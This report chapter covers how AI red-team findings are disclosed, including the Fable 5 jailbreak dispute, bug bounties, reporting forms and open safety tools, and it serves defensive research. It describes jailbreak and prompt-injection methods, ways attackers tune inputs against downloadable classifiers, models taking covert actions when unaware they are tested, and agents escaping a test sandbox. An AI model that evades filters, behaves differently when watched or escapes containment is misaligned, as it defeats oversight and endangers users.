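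## How red-team findings reach developers, rivals and the public

Unlike embedded evaluators, people who find flaws in AI models uninvited have to work out whom to tell. People who find flaws in ordinary software can follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately and publish it after it is fixed. If a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help, and published flaws get a reference number and a severity score. AI companies have copied parts of this routine, but the programmes that pay the most require the finder to sign a secrecy agreement.

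### How a flaw in Fable 5 reached the White House

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters meant to block hacking requests. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which makes its own AI models and sells access to Anthropic's, found a way past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

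Amazon raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to a Politico report relayed in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It's unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. A person familiar with the discussions told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. The next evening the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone.

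A software vendor normally gets a written report and some time to respond. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had read a report that it believed was behind the order, but it wasn't certain. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but someone familiar with the company's position told *Fortune* that it got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

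The two sides also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reported that more than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. Anthropic disputed this, and it's unclear what the suspicion was based on.

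Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. CAISI tested the new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Why AI flaws are harder to repair

The new filter on Fable 5 makes the technique fail nearly every time, but it doesn't remove the flaw, as a software patch usually does. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts might trigger its monitoring. The company also thinks it's probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

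Chance also makes it hard to say what counts as a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. OpenAI's public bounty programme pays for certain prompt injections only if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. An injection that works one time in ten would normally earn the finder nothing, but an attacker who put it in front of 1,000 agents could expect to hijack about 100.

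Developers can also change a hosted model without customers noticing. If an outsider then can't repeat an attack, they can't easily tell whether the company fixed the flaw or merely released a different version.

The same weakness can affect models from many developers. When several ordinary software products share a flawed component, the component's maker can write one patch for all of them. Rival AI models usually have no common component to patch, so each developer has to build and test its own fix. Someone who reports the weakness to only one developer may leave the others exposed.

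Developers also lack a common way to decide which reports are most urgent. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily attackers could find it. If existing tools can do the same thing, the rating is 0 regardless of the other factors.

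Amazon's finding would therefore rate 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic drafted the scale during a dispute over this question, so outsiders have good reason to check its scoring. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working with Anthropic on the scale.

Rating a jailbreak by comparing it with existing tools makes sense. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. That would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but it rates 0 today because every scanner detects it. However, the same rule would lower a jailbreak's rating if rival models became more dangerous, even though the public would be no safer.

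### Researchers without a contract

Suppose the independent researcher in the invented biology test finds the splitting trick while using her own subscription account. To show it works reliably, she has to try it on many forbidden questions, and the developer can't easily tell her apart from someone who wants to grow a virus. The developer may suspend her account before she finishes, and she may have broken its terms of service.

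In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* warned that some researchers feared suspension or legal action if they tested models or published their findings. Shayne Longpre and his co-authors asked major developers to provide a legal safe harbour, by promising not to take legal action against good-faith safety research, and a technical one, by protecting researchers' accounts. Researchers need both because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who has lost access to the model. An open letter urged companies to adopt the proposal.

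Some developers already ran programmes that gave selected researchers access. The 2024 paper called these programmes an inadequate substitute because they represented too little of the research community, had too little funding and weren't independent of the companies' interests.

Developers can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because attackers would make the same claim. They could let researchers register in advance, or restore a researcher's account after reviewing the work. Registration would give developers some control over who tests their models, so it might be better for an outside body to run it.

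In 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described safe-harbour protections as essential. But even a generous safe harbour from one developer has limits. OpenAI's bounty rules, for example, require people who test connections between its agents and outside tools to obey the terms of the companies that run those tools. A developer also can't waive criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, can be a crime even for a researcher who wants to report the model that made them. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave guidance on this.

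Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Disclosure policies accepted reports of attacks that extract a model far more often (90%) than reports of jailbreaks (27%). The companies that specified which AI flaws they accept reports of were typically model providers, so the largest developers are probably easier to report to than most.

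### Bug bounties and their secrecy clauses

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. An earlier Anthropic programme paid up to $15,000. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000. Its previous contest, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation.

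The table compares the programmes. A dash means that the company's announcement doesn't cover the point.

| Programme and date of terms | Who can take part | What it covers | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety (March 2026) | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, biology (July 2026) | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
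| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | Researchers who apply to a public programme | Hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account restrictions; no jailbreaks | – | – |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 (July 2026) | Security researchers | Possible hacking jailbreaks | – | – |

The broadest public programme in the table excludes jailbreaks, and the programmes that pay most for them require secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's model safety programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. A participant who found that a jailbreak also worked on a rival's model would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn the rival.

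It is reasonable to keep a working biology jailbreak secret, but much harder to justify a permanent ban on describing one that no longer works. In ordinary software, researchers who find a flaw can publish it after a deadline, which gives the vendor a reason to fix it quickly. Participants in Anthropic's programme have signed an agreement that gives up that freedom. A researcher who refuses to sign can still publish, but she loses the reward and the programme's free model access, and the developer might suspend her ordinary account.

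Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public sites. This is useful because secrecy can't stop people from using a jailbreak that is already circulating.

### A single form for many developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and other researchers, proposed a broader system with standard reports for AI flaws, developer disclosure programmes that would accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers, and a body to coordinate reports that concern several companies.

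The reporting systems in the 2026 survey were still far from standardised. A form run by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's form for security flaws had seven. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Eight had some process for sharing or coordinating reports, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to their competitors. Many researchers didn't know that some of the developers' channels existed.

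FLARE-AI is the group's attempt to build the missing form. The researcher with the splitting trick would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers determine the later questions, and only six fields are required. She can then download the report or have the system send it to the developers, security agencies and databases she selects.

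She would need to choose carefully where to send a report, because some of the databases are public and a working jailbreak shouldn't go to those before a fix exists. The system doesn't store reports by default, so someone who broke into it wouldn't find a collection of unfixed flaws.

Developers have adopted part of the 2025 plan. The organisations that helped develop FLARE-AI include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT, and several have committed to connecting to it. A commitment to receive reports doesn't oblige a company to fix the flaws or protect the people who report them. The system sends copies of a report to everyone the researcher selects, but it doesn't negotiate a publication date between them, as a coordination body could. CERT does this for software and has begun to handle AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster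 repairs.

### What rival developers tell one another

Developers can also warn one another directly. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes as follows:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and tampering with training data
- threats, such as information about people trying to break into or manipulate models
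- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

About a year later, the Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds, including whole collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare test data and guidance on questions that people could ask for harmless or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing information with AI developers outside its membership.

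The update doesn't show how many warnings members exchanged, which companies contributed or whether any warning led to a repair. One developer may have contributed most of the material while the others mainly read it. Longpre and colleagues may have found little evidence of sharing because members share under the Forum's confidentiality rules, or because they share little. The Forum could publish yearly totals for warnings and repairs without revealing any jailbreaks.

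Competition law is another obstacle because rivals that privately agree on how to run their products can be accused of collusion. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements deal with this, but in a May 2026 briefing it still called for clearer protections for companies that share information (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). According to the briefing, developers also privately tell governments about early red-team results, by mutual agreement and often informally.

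Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, so Amazon could have warned Anthropic about Fable 5 under the agreement. Whether or not it did, the finding reached the White House two days after the model's release. A voluntary agreement between competitors can't settle who should hear about a flaw first when a government also wants to know.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

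In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers tested the models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at whistleblowing or self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. The tests used simulated situations, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off.

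VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models. GPT-4.1 was among the models more open to misuse. These findings were useful to customers because a company choosing between two models from the same developer might have assumed they were equally hard to misuse.

The exercise showed that competitors could, at least once, publish unflattering findings about each other without the arrangement collapsing. It had less influence on release decisions, because customers were already using all the models. By the time the results came out, OpenAI (2025) had also launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on problems such as sycophancy.

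The scores are also a poor basis for ranking the two companies. Each had designed its tests with its own models in mind, and a rival's model might do worse because the instructions or software tools didn't suit it. The tests left out some of the protections that normally apply to customers' requests.

Developers have kept testing one another's models since then, but in less friendly circumstances. Amazon's work on Fable 5 helped to take the model offline, and Anthropic then ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to show that they could do the same things. Neither was a planned exchange, which would have let the companies agree in advance on the questions that caused trouble in June: which model versions to test, how to report urgent flaws and what to publish.

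### When to publish a flaw

Early publication helps most when users can protect themselves. If attackers can hijack an AI agent that reads email, customers who know about the problem can disconnect the agent from their inboxes until the developer fixes it, even if they don't know how the attack works. Ordinary users can do nothing about a biology jailbreak, so a private warning to every affected developer does more good than a public announcement.

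Publication can also push a slow company to act. Longpre and colleagues cite 2010 research on ordinary software in which disclosure led vendors to release patches much faster. This is consistent with Rescorla's finding of no clear improvement in software quality, since a vendor can patch known flaws faster while as many unknown ones remain. Nobody has shown that disclosure also speeds up fixes to AI models, whose developers may have no complete patch to release.

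Anthropic's severity scale counts publication as a risk. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for how easily attackers can find it, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. But the scale doesn't count the benefit of warning other developers, who might otherwise leave the same weakness open for months.

Waiting until every developer has a fix could take a long time. Suppose a flaw affects ten developers and each independently has a 90% chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all ten have fixed it by then is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). If the finder publishes the technique on day 90, she will probably expose at least one unprotected model, but if she waits for the slowest company, the other nine companies' customers may hear nothing for a year.

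She can avoid some of this by publishing in stages. She would tell all the affected developers at once, and warn users immediately if they could protect themselves. After 90 days she would publish which models had the flaw, how serious it was and which fixes worked when she retested them. She would keep the technique private until the remaining developers had repaired their models, or indefinitely if it was dangerous and they couldn't repair them. An independent coordinator would have to check the severity rating, because the finder may want attention and the developer wants reassurance. Anthropic's current bounty terms would not allow her to do any of this without the company's permission.

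## Who can use the safety tools

Retesting a repaired model requires software to run the attack again, and much of that software is free. Anyone can download the framework that UK AISI uses to test new models, the toolkit that Microsoft's red team helped build, or a safeguard model from OpenAI. Developers and evaluators withhold some test questions, which would lose their value if models were trained on them, and the filters in commercial products, which attackers would like to study.

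### Open tools and restricted ones

A test framework is software that gives a model tasks, scores the results and keeps a record. A safeguard model, or classifier, judges whether text is harmful so that a filter can block it. The table lists four open frameworks and two open classifiers.

| Tool | Type | Owner | Version | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Framework for all kinds of test | UK AISI | 0.3.271 (September 2026) | MIT |
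| Petri | Framework for testing behaviour | Meridian Labs | 3.0 (May 2026) | Open source |
| PyRIT | Framework for red-teaming | Microsoft | 1.2.1 (current in December 2026) | MIT |
| Dioptra | Framework for running and tracking experiments | NIST | 1.1.0 (current in May 2026) | CC BY 4.0 where NIST holds copyright |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Classifier | OpenAI | Research preview (October 2025) | Apache 2.0 |
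| Shieldstral | Classifier | Mistral | First release (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the licence notice. CC BY 4.0 requires users to credit NIST. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists PyRIT's licence.

Petri tests AI models for misbehaviour such as deception. One AI model, the auditor, puts the tested model through simulated conversations, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and gave it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, the following May, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic wanted people across the industry to see Petri's results as neutral. A neutral owner removes one reason to distrust the results, but somebody still has to choose which companies' models act as auditor and judge.

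PyRIT automates attacks that unfold over several messages and also lets people attack a model by hand. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page invites contributors with no red-teaming experience. Criminals can download it too, although they could write similar software themselves. According to NIST's *Dioptra* page, developers, buyers and auditors can use Dioptra to test models, and the tool takes snapshots of each experiment so that others can repeat it. Its access controls were still unfinished in May 2026, which could be a problem for an auditor who shares an installation with the developer she is auditing.

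The restricted materials include held-out test sets, banks of hazardous questions, the classifiers in commercial products and the helpful-only models that developers lend to some evaluators. Outsiders can still learn from the published results of a test that uses hazardous questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from ten developers on biology questions that a safe model should decline. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. BioTIER also includes questions that models should always answer, to identify models that refuse too much. Publishing these would do little harm, but publishing the questions that models should decline could show an attacker what to ask.

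### An Inspect test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide demonstrates the framework with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. It has five parts:

1. **The task.** A table holds the questions and the correct answers. In one, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to work out where she will look for it. The stored answer is "pantry".
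2. **The solver.** This is the series of steps the model goes through. Here it reasons step by step, answers, and then criticises its own answer.
3. **The model under test.** The user names it in a one-line command, and can run the same test on another company's model by changing the name.
4. **The scorer.** An AI model compares each reply with the stored answer, because the replies are likely to be sentences rather than single words.
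5. **The log.** Inspect saves a record of the run, which the user can read in a browser to check individual answers.

Changing any of these parts can change the score. For example, a team that leaves out the self-criticism step may get a lower score than another team using the same questions and model. The software also changes quickly. The release history in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten versions from September 2026, so a team that wants to repeat a result exactly needs to know which version produced it.

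The hypothetical biology test could run on the same framework. The virologists' 200 questions would replace the sweater story, and their scoring guides would replace the stored answers. The team could publish its code, but not the questions or the logs.

Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, which a small team can run on any model it can access. The team can also use Inspect to check a company's published score on a public benchmark. Leading evaluators use it too. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

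The same team couldn't reproduce the invented developer's 62%. It doesn't have the questions or the helpful-only model, and the release version would refuse most of the questions if the team wrote its own. Results on public tests can also be hard to reproduce, because a developer may have given its model more attempts or better software tools. A Petri add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by using the standing instructions and surrounding software from a model's real product. Anthropic's staff have both for Claude, but an outsider may have to approximate them.

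### Contaminated tests and private remainders

Publishing a test lets other people check it for mistakes and reuse it. It also lets the questions and answers get into models' training data, which specialists call contamination. The best recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. The problems came from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

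In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. Every leading model it tested could, for some tasks, reproduce either the original programmer's fix or specific details of the problem text. Many developers train on open-source code, which already contained these problems and their solutions, so this doesn't mean that anyone cheated.

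OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so the best score at the time, 80.9%, could have been too high or too low. When a model passes a faulty test, it's hard to tell whether it solved the problem or remembered the original fix.

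OpenAI helped create the benchmark, but outsiders could have done much of the same audit because the problems were public. Mistakes in a secret test can remain until its owner notices them, which is a good reason to let a second team inspect even a test that nobody intends to publish.

OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, which draws on both public and private code. According to OpenAI, the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for faulty tasks as well. The public score can't show whether the models became much better programmers or had seen some of the answers.

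Keeping part of a test private can help detect contamination. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public tasks and 60% on 200 private tasks of the same difficulty. The margin of error on the private score is about 7 percentage points, so the gap is probably real, and contamination is a likely explanation. A private score of 77% would give little reason to suspect it. The public tasks still let outsiders judge how hard the test is and look for mistakes.

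Someone trustworthy still has to run the private part of the test, and its questions won't stay private forever, because a developer that hosts its own model receives them whenever someone tests it. The test's owner therefore has to keep writing new ones, which is expensive if each takes a virologist several hours.

Tests of behaviour can also fail because the model recognises them. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions nearly twice as often when researchers deleted its thoughts about being in a test. Anthropic says models can often tell from artificial details that a situation isn't real. Later models could get better at recognising tests if they train on published scenarios.

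Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and several changes to make the tests harder for models to recognise, and the Dish add-on followed in version 3.0. Petri's auditor writes a new conversation each time, so a model can't simply memorise the answers as it could with a fixed list of questions. A model could still learn what a typical Petri scenario looks like, so developers of such tests could reasonably publish the method and some old scenarios while keeping the newest ones private for a few months.

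### Why OpenAI released a safeguard model

A company with five employees can't easily train its own safeguard classifier. The traditional method requires thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe, and the company has to retrain the classifier if its rules change. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative, a model that OpenAI released in two sizes for anyone to download. The user gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule against posts about cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model.

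OpenAI said it wanted to get feedback from researchers and safety specialists, and to give everyone access to an approach it used internally. In March 2026 it added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers because, according to its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), developers should have safety tools as well as capable models. ROOST, which promotes open safety tools and helped test the classifier, emphasised that nobody can withdraw it. A small company can therefore build a product around it without worrying that OpenAI will change the price or close the service.

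OpenAI kept the more accurate tool, Safety Reasoner, for itself. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them on a strict test in which a classifier has to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The results were:

| Model | Texts judged correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
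| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, larger version, without the safeguard training | 32.5% |

These scores look worse than they are because a text counts as correct only if the classifier judges every policy correctly. A classifier that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right for only 47% of texts. On two public tests without this rule, the released models came within about two points of Safety Reasoner. OpenAI ran all these comparisons itself.

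An independent check would be useful, because open classifiers still miss a lot of harmful text. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 of them on 79,331 pieces of text covering subjects such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. The best, a small model called Qwen Guard, caught 84% of the harmful text. The comparison gives missed harm more weight than false alarms, which makes sense for threats of violence. It would suit the invented biology filter less well, because that filter already blocks too many students and the benchmark didn't cover biological weapons.

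A public classifier also helps attackers. Suppose only one rewording in 1,000 gets a forbidden request past the classifier. If the classifier is private, an attacker may have to send hundreds of suspicious requests from his account before one works, and the developer has a good chance of noticing him. If he has a copy, he can try all 1,000 on his own computer and send only the one that works. He can also use the classifier's internals to search for a weakness instead of guessing.

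Meta acknowledged this risk for an earlier classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the model description on Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* page, Meta says open release lets attackers construct inputs designed to mislead the classifier. Meta released it anyway, and says it has since published a second version to help developers reduce such attacks.

An attacker can download gpt-oss-safeguard but may not know which policy a particular company has written for it. This makes testing attacks on his own copy less reliable, although a trick that confuses the model under one policy may work under others. He might also hide instructions to the classifier in his text. When OpenAI tested how well the models resisted a similar attack in ordinary chat, the larger version passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the models they were built from. OpenAI considers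 this less important because users shouldn't be chatting with a classifier. But classifiers read text from people who may be trying to fool them, so companies should test how well a classifier resists hidden instructions before relying on it.

The case for releasing a classifier is strongest when the alternative is no filter. It is weaker for the exact classifier and threshold that a leading developer uses in its biology safeguards, because a few extra successful attacks could matter much more there. OpenAI's decision to release a classifier fits this distinction fairly well. OpenAI added no biology or hacking data when it trained the classifier, and concluded that its earlier assessment of the worst misuse of gpt-oss still applied.

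Other developers restrict who can download a classifier. *BioSafe-Guard*, which flags requests to design toxins, is available only to verified researchers, and its developers check each applicant by hand. Recipients must promise not to pass it on or use it to get around biosecurity screening. The developers can withdraw access at any time, but they have no obvious way to delete copies already downloaded. The licence also bans commercial use, so a small biotechnology company couldn't use the classifier to protect its own product.

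### Expertise, computing power and language

A team needs more than a free framework. UK AISI's playbook lists the other requirements, including a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to record and control calls to AI companies, and computers for hosting models. Teams attempting serious evaluation have each tended to build these from scratch, so the institute now publishes its methods and some of its code. The instructions on isolating a test are especially important for hacking evaluations, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by escaping from a test environment that specialists had built.

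Safeguards can take a lot of computing power too. In some launches, OpenAI has spent as much as 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning. It saves money by using small, fast classifiers to choose which text a slower one reads, and smaller companies can do the same. Mistral's Shieldstral classifier runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). It gives a score instead of writing out its reasoning, and the user can choose the threshold. Mistral doesn't offer it as an online service, so *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains how users can run it themselves. The smallest classifiers, including Prompt Guard, don't need a graphics card.

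Companies also have commercial reasons to promote open tools. Mistral belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* presents as a way to build and share such tools. NVIDIA sells the chips that many of these tools run on.

Safety tools offer less help to people who work in less common languages. Meta trained the larger version of Prompt Guard on attacks in several languages but recommends the smaller one mainly for English. BioSafe-Guard's makers warn that it may not work on requests in other languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's general knowledge in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. The exam didn't test how well the model spots harmful text, but a company in Nigeria would have good reason to check it on Yoruba examples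 before using it, and would probably have to write and label those examples itself.

An open licence for a test framework doesn't give anyone permission to attack a particular company's model, so researchers still face the account bans and legal risks described earlier.

The cost of running a test depends mostly on how much text the model reads and writes. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens. If a small team asks the release version of the invented biology model 200 questions ten times each, and each exchange uses 2,000 tokens, the team pays $40. An agent might use two million tokens on each attempt at a hacking task, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $20,000, and comparing five models would cost $100,000. These prices are invented, but they show why a student who can afford to repeat a quiz may not be able to afford to repeat an agent test.

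Reading the results can cost even more. METR and Redwood used $400,000 of free credits in the Hugging Face investigation, or about $300 per transcript. Few university groups could have paid that, and a group that accepts such credits from a developer depends on the company it is investigating.

Some governments offer computing power to researchers. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public computers and credits donated by companies. Britain's AI Research Resource provides time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. These machines are most useful for testing open-weight models, which researchers can run without asking the developer. Researchers can't run a model on them if its developer keeps the weights private, so they still have to buy access or ask the company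 for credits. A public fund could pay the normal price for that access, so researchers wouldn't have to ask for credits from the company whose model they are testing.

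## Early access for defenders to models with strong hacking ability

Paying isn't enough to get full access to the models that are best at hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI vet applicants and offer these models first, or with fewer safeguards, to people who repair and protect software. They aim to let defenders fix flaws before attackers have similar tools, an approach Landolt and colleagues also recommend.

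### What a head start requires

Early access works only if defenders find flaws before attackers get a comparable model, users install the repairs in time, and nobody leaks access to the model. For example, if a model finds 1,000 flaws in a popular program, programmers repair half of them before attackers catch up, and 60% of users install the update, the average user is protected from only 300. Users who don't install the update may be worse off, because attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack within hours.

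Every extra member makes a leak more likely. If each has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use the model during the head start, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200 (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A stolen password is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close the account, but an attacker could still find many flaws in a weekend.

### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

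Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as able to beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it.

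Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so a scan using 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,750.

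In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that the company was merging Glasswing with a separate programme for vetted security staff. The combined programme has three tiers and takes applications. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations must give their registration details. For the two higher tiers, organisations must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic reviews applications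 for the top tier with the US government. It keeps members' data to watch for misuse, but exempts some organisations from this.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of how much each access tier allows, in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations and five attempts at each. Without membership, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point during the attempt, and the other four succeeded. In the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%.

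Without safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The filters therefore did not restrain a middle-tier member on this test. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise it relies on admitting the right people and noticing if they misbehave.

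### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began with looser admission rules. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity automatically and then get fewer refusals on security work. According to Willison (2026), the company Persona checked a photo of their government ID, and the best tools still required a separate application. A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI added higher tiers and a model trained for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

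The news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But the company reviews every application. Trusted access is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Decision target of two days; no default cap on users |
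| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks and writing attack code | Target of two weeks, currently longer; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | No target; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | Generally standard safeguards on the newest models |
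| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, with specialised hacking models | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

According to OpenAI, individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher generally gets the newest general models with the same safeguards as any other customer. She must also protect her account with a physical security key, which OpenAI has required of individual members since September.

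Organisations without their own security specialists can get help indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names approved partners, such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, that use the models on their clients' behalf. The clients never get access to the models.

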